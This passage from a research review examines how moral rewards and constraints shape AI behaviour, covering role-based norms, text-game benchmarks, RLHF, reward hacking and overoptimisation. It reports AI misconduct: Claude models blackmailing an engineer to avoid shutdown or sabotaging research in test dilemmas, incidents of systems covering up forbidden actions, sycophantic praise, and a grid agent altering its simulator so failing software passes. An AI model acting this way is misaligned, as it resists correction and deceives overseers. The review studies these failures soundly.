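Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that, even if the numbers are complete and consistent, a preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. Someone may prefer an answer because it is honest, kind or short, and these reasons lead to different choices in the next case. A designer who wants a system to extend people's judgements to new situations therefore needs to model the values that produced the preferences.

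They propose that designers align an AI system with the norms of its role instead of with anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate these norms, which would differ between systems. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. In the case of the false expense claim, the assistant would have a reason to refuse even though its user wants the money, because helping with fraud is not part of a good assistant's role.

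They also argue that much current training already works this way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are rarely its users, and developers ask them whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. Their ratings are therefore judgements about whether the answer meets a standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this interpretation and adds that the standard is fixed once data collection ends, while users and their society keep changing.

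This makes the proposal more compatible with reward functions than it first appears. A developer can fit a reward model to judgements about a role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such training as a step in the right direction. They object to the claim that the reward represents what a person values overall, and to systems that maximise it across every situation. A reward that changes with the user's request does not solve the second problem. If an assistant receives 10 for easy requests and 6 for hard ones, and maximises its total over the day, it has an incentive to nudge the user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would remove this incentive by giving the assistant preferences only between outcomes with the same sequence of requests, so that it had no preference about which requests came. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

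The proposal's weak point is the content of the roles. A letting agent who turns away tenants because of their religion may be doing what landlords expect of the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would exclude such norms by requiring agreement from everyone affected, including tenants. This brings back the question of how people with opposed interests can agree, although agreeing on what a letting agent may do is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible worlds.

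### Recasting moral theories as rankings of outcomes

A reward function naturally suits consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Defenders of moral rewards can answer objections about duties and rights by counting facts about the act itself among its consequences. If "I broke a promise" is part of the outcome, a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes one that ranks outcomes containing a broken promise very low. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. Lisa Dargasz's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes that whether this works for every moral theory is highly contested.

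The answer shows that rankings can represent duties. They can even represent a duty not to break one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs, if each person has a separate ranking in which their own broken promises count for more. It is harder to represent a duty not to break one promise today to prevent oneself from breaking two later. The ranking would have to treat today's breach as worse than tomorrow's when the person chooses today, and tomorrow's as worse when the person chooses tomorrow. A standard reward function does not easily allow this because it adds up penalties over time.

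A ranking of outcomes must also meet certain conditions before it can be turned into a reward. It must satisfy independence and continuity to give numbers that an agent can average using the probabilities of outcomes, and it must also satisfy the fifth condition to give a Markov reward. A moral theory with absolute prohibitions can rank outcomes clearly and still violate continuity.

Some moral theories also don't require people to do the best thing available. Most of us think running into a burning house to save a stranger is admirable but optional. Ranking the rescue above waiting outside requires a maximising agent to run in, while ranking them equally fails to show that the rescue is better. A theorist could permit every action above some threshold in the ranking, but an agent that followed this rule would no longer be maximising.

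Even where a moral theory can be recast as a ranking of outcomes, the ranking comes from the theory. Someone has to know that breaking a particular promise is wrong before writing that into the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that expected utility in general can fit any behaviour, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. The defence therefore supports using reward functions to write down moral views that people already hold, but it doesn't support the hope that an agent could discover those views by maximising reward.

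### Constraints on the policy

A designer who accepts these objections can leave the task in the reward and put the ethics elsewhere. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, have the agent find the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy a moral principle:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here V(π) is the return of policy π, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral and false otherwise. Ethics shaping changes the reward, whereas this design keeps the reward unchanged and rules out immoral policies. Svegliato and colleagues separate moral requirements from the task objective because small changes to an objective can produce large and unexpected changes in behaviour, and because a combined objective has to convert between moral considerations and task success, which may have no common unit.

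Svegliato and colleagues base their simplest version on divine command theory. The designer lists forbidden states, and a moral policy must have no chance of entering any of them. If scattering the herd is forbidden, the drone takes the detour, even if the reward for a delivery rises from 100 to a million. At that reward, a drone with a fixed penalty would fly straight over the herd. Svegliato and colleagues call the return that an agent gives up the "price of morality" and measure it in the state where the loss is greatest. At the drone's starting point the loss is 32.5, the difference in return between the two routes when there is no penalty.

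The method finds the best moral policy by rewriting the problem in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions given less weight. The return and the forbidden-state rule are both linear in these frequencies, so linear programming can solve the problem. In driving simulations, the method met the moral requirements set for it. In a study, planning and robotics experts made fewer mistakes and needed less time with this method than when they changed the decision model directly.

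When no policy satisfies the principle, the method reports this, and Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the system. An agent with a weighted reward would choose the least bad policy without reporting a problem. But a strict rule can forbid too much, just as giving safety strict priority would keep a car parked.

Their framework for prima facie duties, which are duties that can give way to stronger ones, avoids this by using numbers again. The designer gives each neglected duty a penalty and sets a tolerance τ that the expected total penalty must stay below. This keeps the duties separate from the task, but someone must still decide how many small lies are as bad as one serious one. An agent that maximises its task reward also has a reason to neglect duties as far as the tolerance allows whenever doing so helps with the task. Their version of virtue ethics avoids penalties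 by permitting only actions that match examples of good conduct, so its quality depends on the examples.

### An agent that acts on reasons

Constraints forbid actions, but some duties require an agent to drop its task and act. Dargasz built an agent that handles both. It delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it can bump people into the water and where people sometimes fall in on their own. The agent uses rules to derive its duties from facts: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off, and if someone is in the water, rescue them. It also has a priority order for cases where no action satisfies both rules.

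The agent starts without any rules. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and which fact gave rise to that duty. The agent adds the rule and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time. If it later faces a conflict between duties it has not ranked, it chooses between them at random. When the agent has a duty not to do something, it avoids actions that seem likely to violate that duty and continues its delivery with the remaining actions. When it has a duty to do something, a separate neural network trained to fulfill that duty takes control.

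In Dargasz's experiments, the judge taught the agent that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing them. Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum of rewards, using the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. She tested each agent for 1,000 episodes in the same simulation.

| | Agent with rules | Agent with weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
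| Rescues, out of episodes in which someone fell in | 631 of 631 | 874 of 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with weighted rewards behaved better by almost any standard. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and waited there instead of finishing its delivery. The agent with rules pushed someone in all 44 episodes in which its duties conflicted, because its rules gave priority to hurrying regardless of how much time was left.

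This weakness grew when Dargasz made the outcomes uncertain. In a state where the two duties conflicted, pushing past the person on the bridge knocked them into the water half the time. When the drowning person had a 30% chance of dying at each step, the agent knocked someone in during 450 of 1,000 trials and completed the rescue in only 413. The agent kept the same priority as when the odds were better. Dargasz points out that the judge did not know the odds either, so the priority was reasonable given what the judge knew. But a human rescuer who saw how these attempts turned out would presumably reconsider.

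The rules do have practical advantages. Anyone can read the agent's reasons and correct a particular one. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, she had to retrain only the rescue network, while the other agent needed a newly calculated weight and complete retraining. On a map of 81 squares, calculating the weight exceeded the two-hour limit, but the agent with rules still worked.

This design still uses rewards, since each network learns its duty from one. By the judge's standard, stepping onto an occupied bridge was wrong, but the network had lost points only for pushing people off, so it learned to walk onto the bridge and stop before hitting anyone. The judge's standard also required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network, which earned its reward once the water was empty, went to the nearest person.

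## Agents and language models trained on moral rewards

On a small map with one bridge, Dargasz's rescue network learned only what its reward covered. Text adventure games gave researchers a larger testing ground. The player types commands, the program describes what happens, and solving puzzles earns points. The stories involve many kinds of theft, cruelty and kindness, but their writers awarded points with little regard for the morality of the player's actions.

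### Text games with a moral score

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test from 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. They followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. In one scene the player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and in another earns nothing for helping an old man.

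Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the lines that mattered morally. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students marked an act if it was morally relevant under at least one of five traditions: law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. "Bad" here means bad in one respect, so stealing medicine to save a life would still count as theft.

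Hendrycks and colleagues meant these labels for scoring the agents, not for training them. The agents got their moral signal from a separate language model, which had learned from examples of everyday moral judgements. At each turn a second language model proposed commands, and a Q-learning network estimated the return from each. If the moral model's score f(a) for a command was above a threshold τ, the researchers subtracted 10 from the estimate:

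Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

They call this policy shaping because it changes the agent's choice without changing the reward. The ten-point penalty is large enough to act as a ban. For comparison, they also tried reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent acted immorally and left it to learn from the lower reward. In other versions, they replaced the moral model with the students' labels to show what a perfect moral judge would achieve.

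The agents tended to get stuck early, so the researchers started them at five different places along the expert's route. In the table, harm is the total seriousness of the immoral acts against others in one episode, and completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Agent | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No moral signal | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping with the moral model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
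| Policy shaping with the moral model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping with the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping with the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the moral model reduced harm by 39%, and the agent lost almost no points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which does not match its figures. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. It dropped from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist* but rose from 1.76 to 2.39 in *Cutthroats*.

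When both used the students' labels, the ban removed 96% of the harm and the penalty removed 60%. One likely reason for the gap is that losing half a point cannot outweigh the reward for a puzzle worth more than that. Another is that an agent has to do something wrong before it can learn from the penalty, whereas a ban applies from the first move. Consistent with the second reason, policy shaping lowered the rate of immoral acts at every stage of training.

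Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reward shaping has one advantage because the reward comes after the act and can take its consequences into account. The moral model in policy shaping received only a short sentence made from the command, so "I press the button" would seem harmless whatever the button did. The model was also unreliable, and its accuracy on a hard set of moral questions was only 63.4%.

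The choice of moral theory affected which harms remained. When the researchers replaced the moral model with one inspired by utilitarianism, which estimates how pleasant a situation is, total harm rose to 2.44, but harm from the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

These results don't show that agents can behave well without losing points, because the trained agents may not have got far enough for the ban on immoral acts to lower their scores much. None of them earned even 4% of the available points. The experts, who finished the games, did 14.12 points of harm on the way, although their walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts. Some puzzles apparently can't be solved without an immoral act, so an agent that obeyed the ban would have to give up on them.

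MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, applies the same idea to interactive story games by professional writers. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the games' labels, which cover game points, achievements, harm to others' welfare, power-seeking and thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, betrayal and spying. Thirty of the games are for testing. The power score adds up an agent's gains in money, well-being, influence and physical power with equal weights, so, like any weighted sum, it depends on the choice of units.

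*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off in one of these games. Its method of restraining agents cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the restrained agents earned 76% of the reward that an unrestrained agent earned.

### Reward models and the penalty for drift

Chatbot developers need to score whole answers, and they usually do this with a reward model. Banning single commands is of little use because a chatbot can word an answer in many ways and can mislead even when every sentence is correct.

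To train a reward model, researchers show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a neural network r, which gives each answer a number, to the raters' choices. They use the same noisy-choice model as for comparing clips, with this number in place of a clip's total reward and β set to 1.

A language model can compare answers in place of human raters. Developers give it a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer", and train the reward model on its comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method of this kind, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers can also have a language model grade each answer directly, without comparisons.

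They then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. If π is the chatbot's policy and π₀ is the policy of the original model, the aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over many prompts x and the chatbot's own answers y. The first term is the reward. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Wu and Lin used to compare an agent with the people around it. Here it measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the original model, and λ sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the chatbot's language fluent and limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

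If training succeeds completely, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model in place of the prior. An answer the original model would never give therefore stays impossible, however high its reward, just as the agent in Cake or Death could never adopt a utility function missing from its list.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot can praise the plan or point out its flaw, and 70% of raters prefer the praise. With enough comparisons, the reward model will score the praise higher by about 0.85, the logarithm of 70/30. The table shows how often the chatbot praises the plan after training.

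| Price of drifting, λ | Original model praises half the time | Original model praises one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 77% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 99.8% |

When λ is 1 and the original model favors neither option, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split, much like the matching population that Brennan and colleagues describe. When λ is small, the chatbot almost always acts on the majority's preference, even if three raters in ten reject it. When λ is large, drifting from the original model is heavily penalized, so that model's tendencies matter as much as the reward.

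None of these numbers measures whether praise makes the user better off. The reward model has learned which answers people choose, and they choose for many reasons. If the developers had asked which answer was more honest, most raters might have picked the one that mentions the flaw, and the same algorithm would have taught the chatbot to mention it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, such ratings are judgements of how well an answer meets a standard, so the moral content of the reward depends on the question the raters answer.

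Asking raters a better question does not fully solve the problem, because raters who miss the flaw will still call the praise honest. People can inspect written principles, but the language model that applies them may misinterpret a case. A reward model can therefore accurately reflect raters' approval, or one language model's interpretation of the principles, and still be wrong about what the chatbot should say.

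### Moral formulas in the prisoner's dilemma

Designers can avoid both raters and reward models by writing the moral reward as a formula. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

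*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about contributing to a common fund. Even when the prompt set out a moral context, the models often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, with two moral rewards. The duty-based reward punishes the betrayal of a cooperative partner:

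R = −3 if the agent defects and its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

The utilitarian reward adds the players' payoffs together:

R = agent's payoff + opponent's payoff

The model also received −6 whenever it replied with anything other than one of the two permitted moves. This penalty has nothing to do with ethics and only teaches the model to play the game.

To see how the formulas differ, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. After a round in which the opponent cooperated, the rewards are:

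| What happens this round | Agent's payoff | Duty-based reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Both rewards favour cooperation here, but they differ once the opponent has defected. The duty then no longer applies, so the duty-based agent scores 0 whatever it does and may retaliate or forgive. The utilitarian agent still adds 2 to the total by cooperating, so it should keep cooperating with an opponent who defects in every round, even though it would earn nothing for itself. The duty-based formula needs a record of the opponent's last move, a small example of adding past events to the state.

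The researchers also combined the duty with the ordinary payoff. With the payoffs above, defecting earns the agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Any penalty above 1 therefore outweighs the gain within a single round, and a penalty of 3 is well above that.

The model learned moral strategies from these rewards. A model that had first learned a selfish strategy from the ordinary payoffs abandoned it when the researchers switched to a moral reward. This is encouraging for correcting agents that have already been trained, but it also suggests that a later selfish reward could remove the moral strategy.

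Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models, without further training, on four other two-player games: stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and a coordination game in which both players do best by defecting. They measured moral regret, the difference between the moral reward an agent earned and the most it could have earned. Some strategies carried over to several games. The coordination game is the most revealing test of the utilitarian model, because defection there gives the highest combined payoff. Utilitarian training transferred poorly to this game, which suggests that the model had learned to cooperate rather than to compare total payoffs.

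*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the experiment on similar grounds. It argues that the long training and the close resemblance between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model learned anything general. It also objects that the reward depends only on the final move, so nobody can tell how the model chose it. *MoralReason* therefore applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning as well, so that a model learns to deliberate according to a particular ethical tradition.

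The method's strength is its transparency, since anyone can read the two formulas, see that they imply different ways to treat a defector, and argue about which is right. This transparency depends on the game, which provides the clear definition of betrayal and the number for each player's welfare that the formulas need. Both are missing when a chatbot advises someone on whether to report a colleague.

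### Cases like the test, or reasons

Developers of larger models rely more on examples and written descriptions of good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of moral training at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, an AI agent that reads a company's email learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail the engineer. Others let the agent sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

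To reduce this misbehaviour, the researchers generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a temptation like those in the test, and kept only those in which it resists. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, a small gain given how closely the examples resembled the test.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated answers, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model still resisted temptation but was more likely to explain why. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

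In the most efficient data, a user asks for advice about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. The assistant only gives advice and faces no temptation itself. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the test.

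| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the assistant resists | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with better reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with unrevised answers | 19% |
| Advice to users, with answers revised against the constitution | about 1% |

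Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The fifth row shows that without this step, advice did no better than plain cases like those in the test. The subject of the conversations therefore cannot explain the improvement on its own, and much of it came from the quality of the reasons. The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens is also not purely one between advice and cases, because the cases did not go through the same revision.

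Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. They suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it absorbed before its safety training, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The stories described a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. They did not involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different set-up and cover only blackmail, so they don't show that documents work less well than advice.

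### Where the reward comes in

Most of these experiments do not use a reward, which would score the model's own behaviour. In training on examples, the model learns to predict the words of an answer that someone has already selected. In training on documents and stories, it learns to predict the text, as it did when it first learned from books and websites.

Selecting examples comes closest to using a reward, because keeping the good answers and discarding the rest is like scoring them 1 and 0. Kutasov and colleagues selected one set of answers with a language model that checked whether the assistant had resisted temptation, and another with the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbots. The second set worked even worse than the first. The researchers believe that this reward model, which had learned from conversations, was poorly calibrated about how an agent should act in such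 situations, for example when it has access to someone's email.

The researchers next applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already trained on the constitutional documents. The training used situations that test whether a model avoids harm. The benefits of the documents persisted, and the models continued to improve. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to some of the situations, although the tools were not useful for the user's request. Scores on the fictional dilemmas then rose somewhat faster. Kutasov and colleagues also report similar results from using their sets of dilemmas in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

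The formula for the chatbot that praises business plans helps to explain why the order matters. Training on documents and examples changes π₀, the model from which reward training starts. With λ at 1, a model that began by praising half the time ended at 70%, while one that began at 10% ended at 21% under the same reward. A developer who improves the starting model relies less on the reward and is less exposed to its mistakes. But Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in later training, and they list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

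### How far moral training carries over

Training on cases like the test produced good test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the fictional dilemma. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases. Such training can do harm even when it improves test scores, because it removes a warning sign without fixing the fault. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall on the audits.

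Examples of good behaviour may not determine which values a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then gave them identical training on behaviour. The models adopted different values in new situations. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because several reward functions can fit the same record of choices. The documents seem to play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, guiding how the learner interprets the examples.

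Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

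The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues show that good training can carry over from advice to action, a substantial generalization, but they measured this on three kinds of dilemma and one set of audits, mostly with small and medium-sized models. Their results also include signs of the narrowness that Lindsey describes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may learn what a character called Claude values without acting on those values in every role.

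The evidence of transfer is stronger for narrower problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each fault already had a public test that the agents could use to measure progress. Nobody has a comparable test for acting well in unforeseen situations, where developers most need the training to carry over.

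It is also unclear how well a model's stated reasons reflect what determines its choices. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' data are explanations addressed to a user, and the models were trained with their private reasoning switched off. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore learn to give admirable explanations while something else determines what it does, and people could not detect this by reading the explanations.

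## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect moral reward

Rewarding a model for admirable explanations tends to produce admirable explanations, whether or not the model's conduct improves. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Ji and colleagues base their objection to defining complex human values as reward functions on this law, but mention it in only half a sentence. The law alone settles little, because it doesn't specify when a measure fails, how badly, or whether a nearly correct measure is much safer than a poor one.

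### A reward that counts two values out of three

Suppose a care robot has 12 hours a day to divide among safety, comfort and privacy, which matter equally to its patients. Privacy takes time because the robot has to knock, wait for an answer and leave when asked. Each value has diminishing returns, with x hours worth √x. The designer's reward counts safety and comfort but omits privacy. Before training, the robot follows a default routine that happens to give privacy 4 hours and leaves the robot idle for half the day.

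| Stage of training | Safety (hours) | Comfort (hours) | Privacy (hours) | Idle (hours) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Early | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| Late | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| Highest possible reward | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Early training does what the designer hoped, because the robot can increase its reward by using its idle time. After that, it can increase its reward only by taking time from privacy. The last hour taken from privacy raises the reward by 0.21 and lowers the true value by 0.79. A designer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement throughout training.

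The harm in this example arises because the omitted value, privacy, competes with the rewarded ones for a scarce resource, time, and because the robot keeps optimising after the easy gains have run out. If privacy took no time, the robot would have no reason to cut it. A wrong weight is much less harmful here than an omission. If the reward counted privacy at half its proper weight, the robot would end up spending 1.33 hours on it, and the true value would be 5.77, which is 4% below the maximum of 6. Goodhart's law is therefore a stronger objection to a moral reward that omits a value than to one whose weights are slightly off.

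### When improving a proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether improving a proxy, the reward that an agent actually optimises, could ever reduce the true reward. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

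In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must follow a definite plan. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing included.

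Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1. If the robot instead tosses a coin and cleans only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its proxy score and true reward both average 0.5. Switching to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases: they rank every policy the same way, or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it, so each reward function acts like an even slope across the space of policies. If two slopes face in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. The set of all policies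 always includes such a step, because its policies can vary slightly in every direction. Deterministic policies are separate points in the space, so there may be no policy where the harmful step leads. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because they too can vary in every direction.

This makes it hard to reward a narrow task without disturbing wider values. If the true reward represents those values, the task reward is a proxy for it and is almost certain to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people should use learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy before deploying it.

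They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it includes pairs of policies that would never come up in training. An agent learning to wash dishes won't come across a policy that solves climate change, so it does no harm if the proxy misranks that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated functions and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how much damage to expect.

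### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then recorded how the gold score changed as they optimised language models against each proxy.

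They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the chatbot and the original model. The gold scores followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling works best at d = 2, which means picking from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

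Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it. The penalty's effect resembled stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds more widely, such a penalty limits how much training changes a chatbot but doesn't make the changes better.

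Simple random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be about 1 point above average on the gold score, so the gold score still improves, but by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers it scores highest.

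Some developers train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

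√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A K well below log M wastes data, and a K well above it risks over-optimisation. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

It also implies that further improvement soon requires far more comparisons. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a K of about 7. A million support about 14, which raises the gain by 41%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. That is discouraging for moral rewards, since comparisons about rare emergencies are hard to collect in large numbers.

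The gold standard in these experiments was always another model, so the curves measure how far optimisation makes a proxy diverge from the judgements it learned from. Any moral error in those judgements is additional to what the curves measure.

### From disappointing to catastrophic

None of these curves shows a disaster, since even the fully optimised care robot has a true value of 4.90, compared with 4 before training. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theorists usually compare an agent with the best possible one, which does not distinguish a missed opportunity from a catastrophe. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. A robot that knocks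 over a vase falls slightly below the baseline. An agent whose result is closer to the orthogonal value has undone more of what past human effort achieved.

The same three researchers had already considered when a capable agent would do this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment well. They prove that to avoid catastrophe, the reward must contain at least

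(1 / p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking whichever outcome is easiest. When p is small, the designer has to specify a great many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

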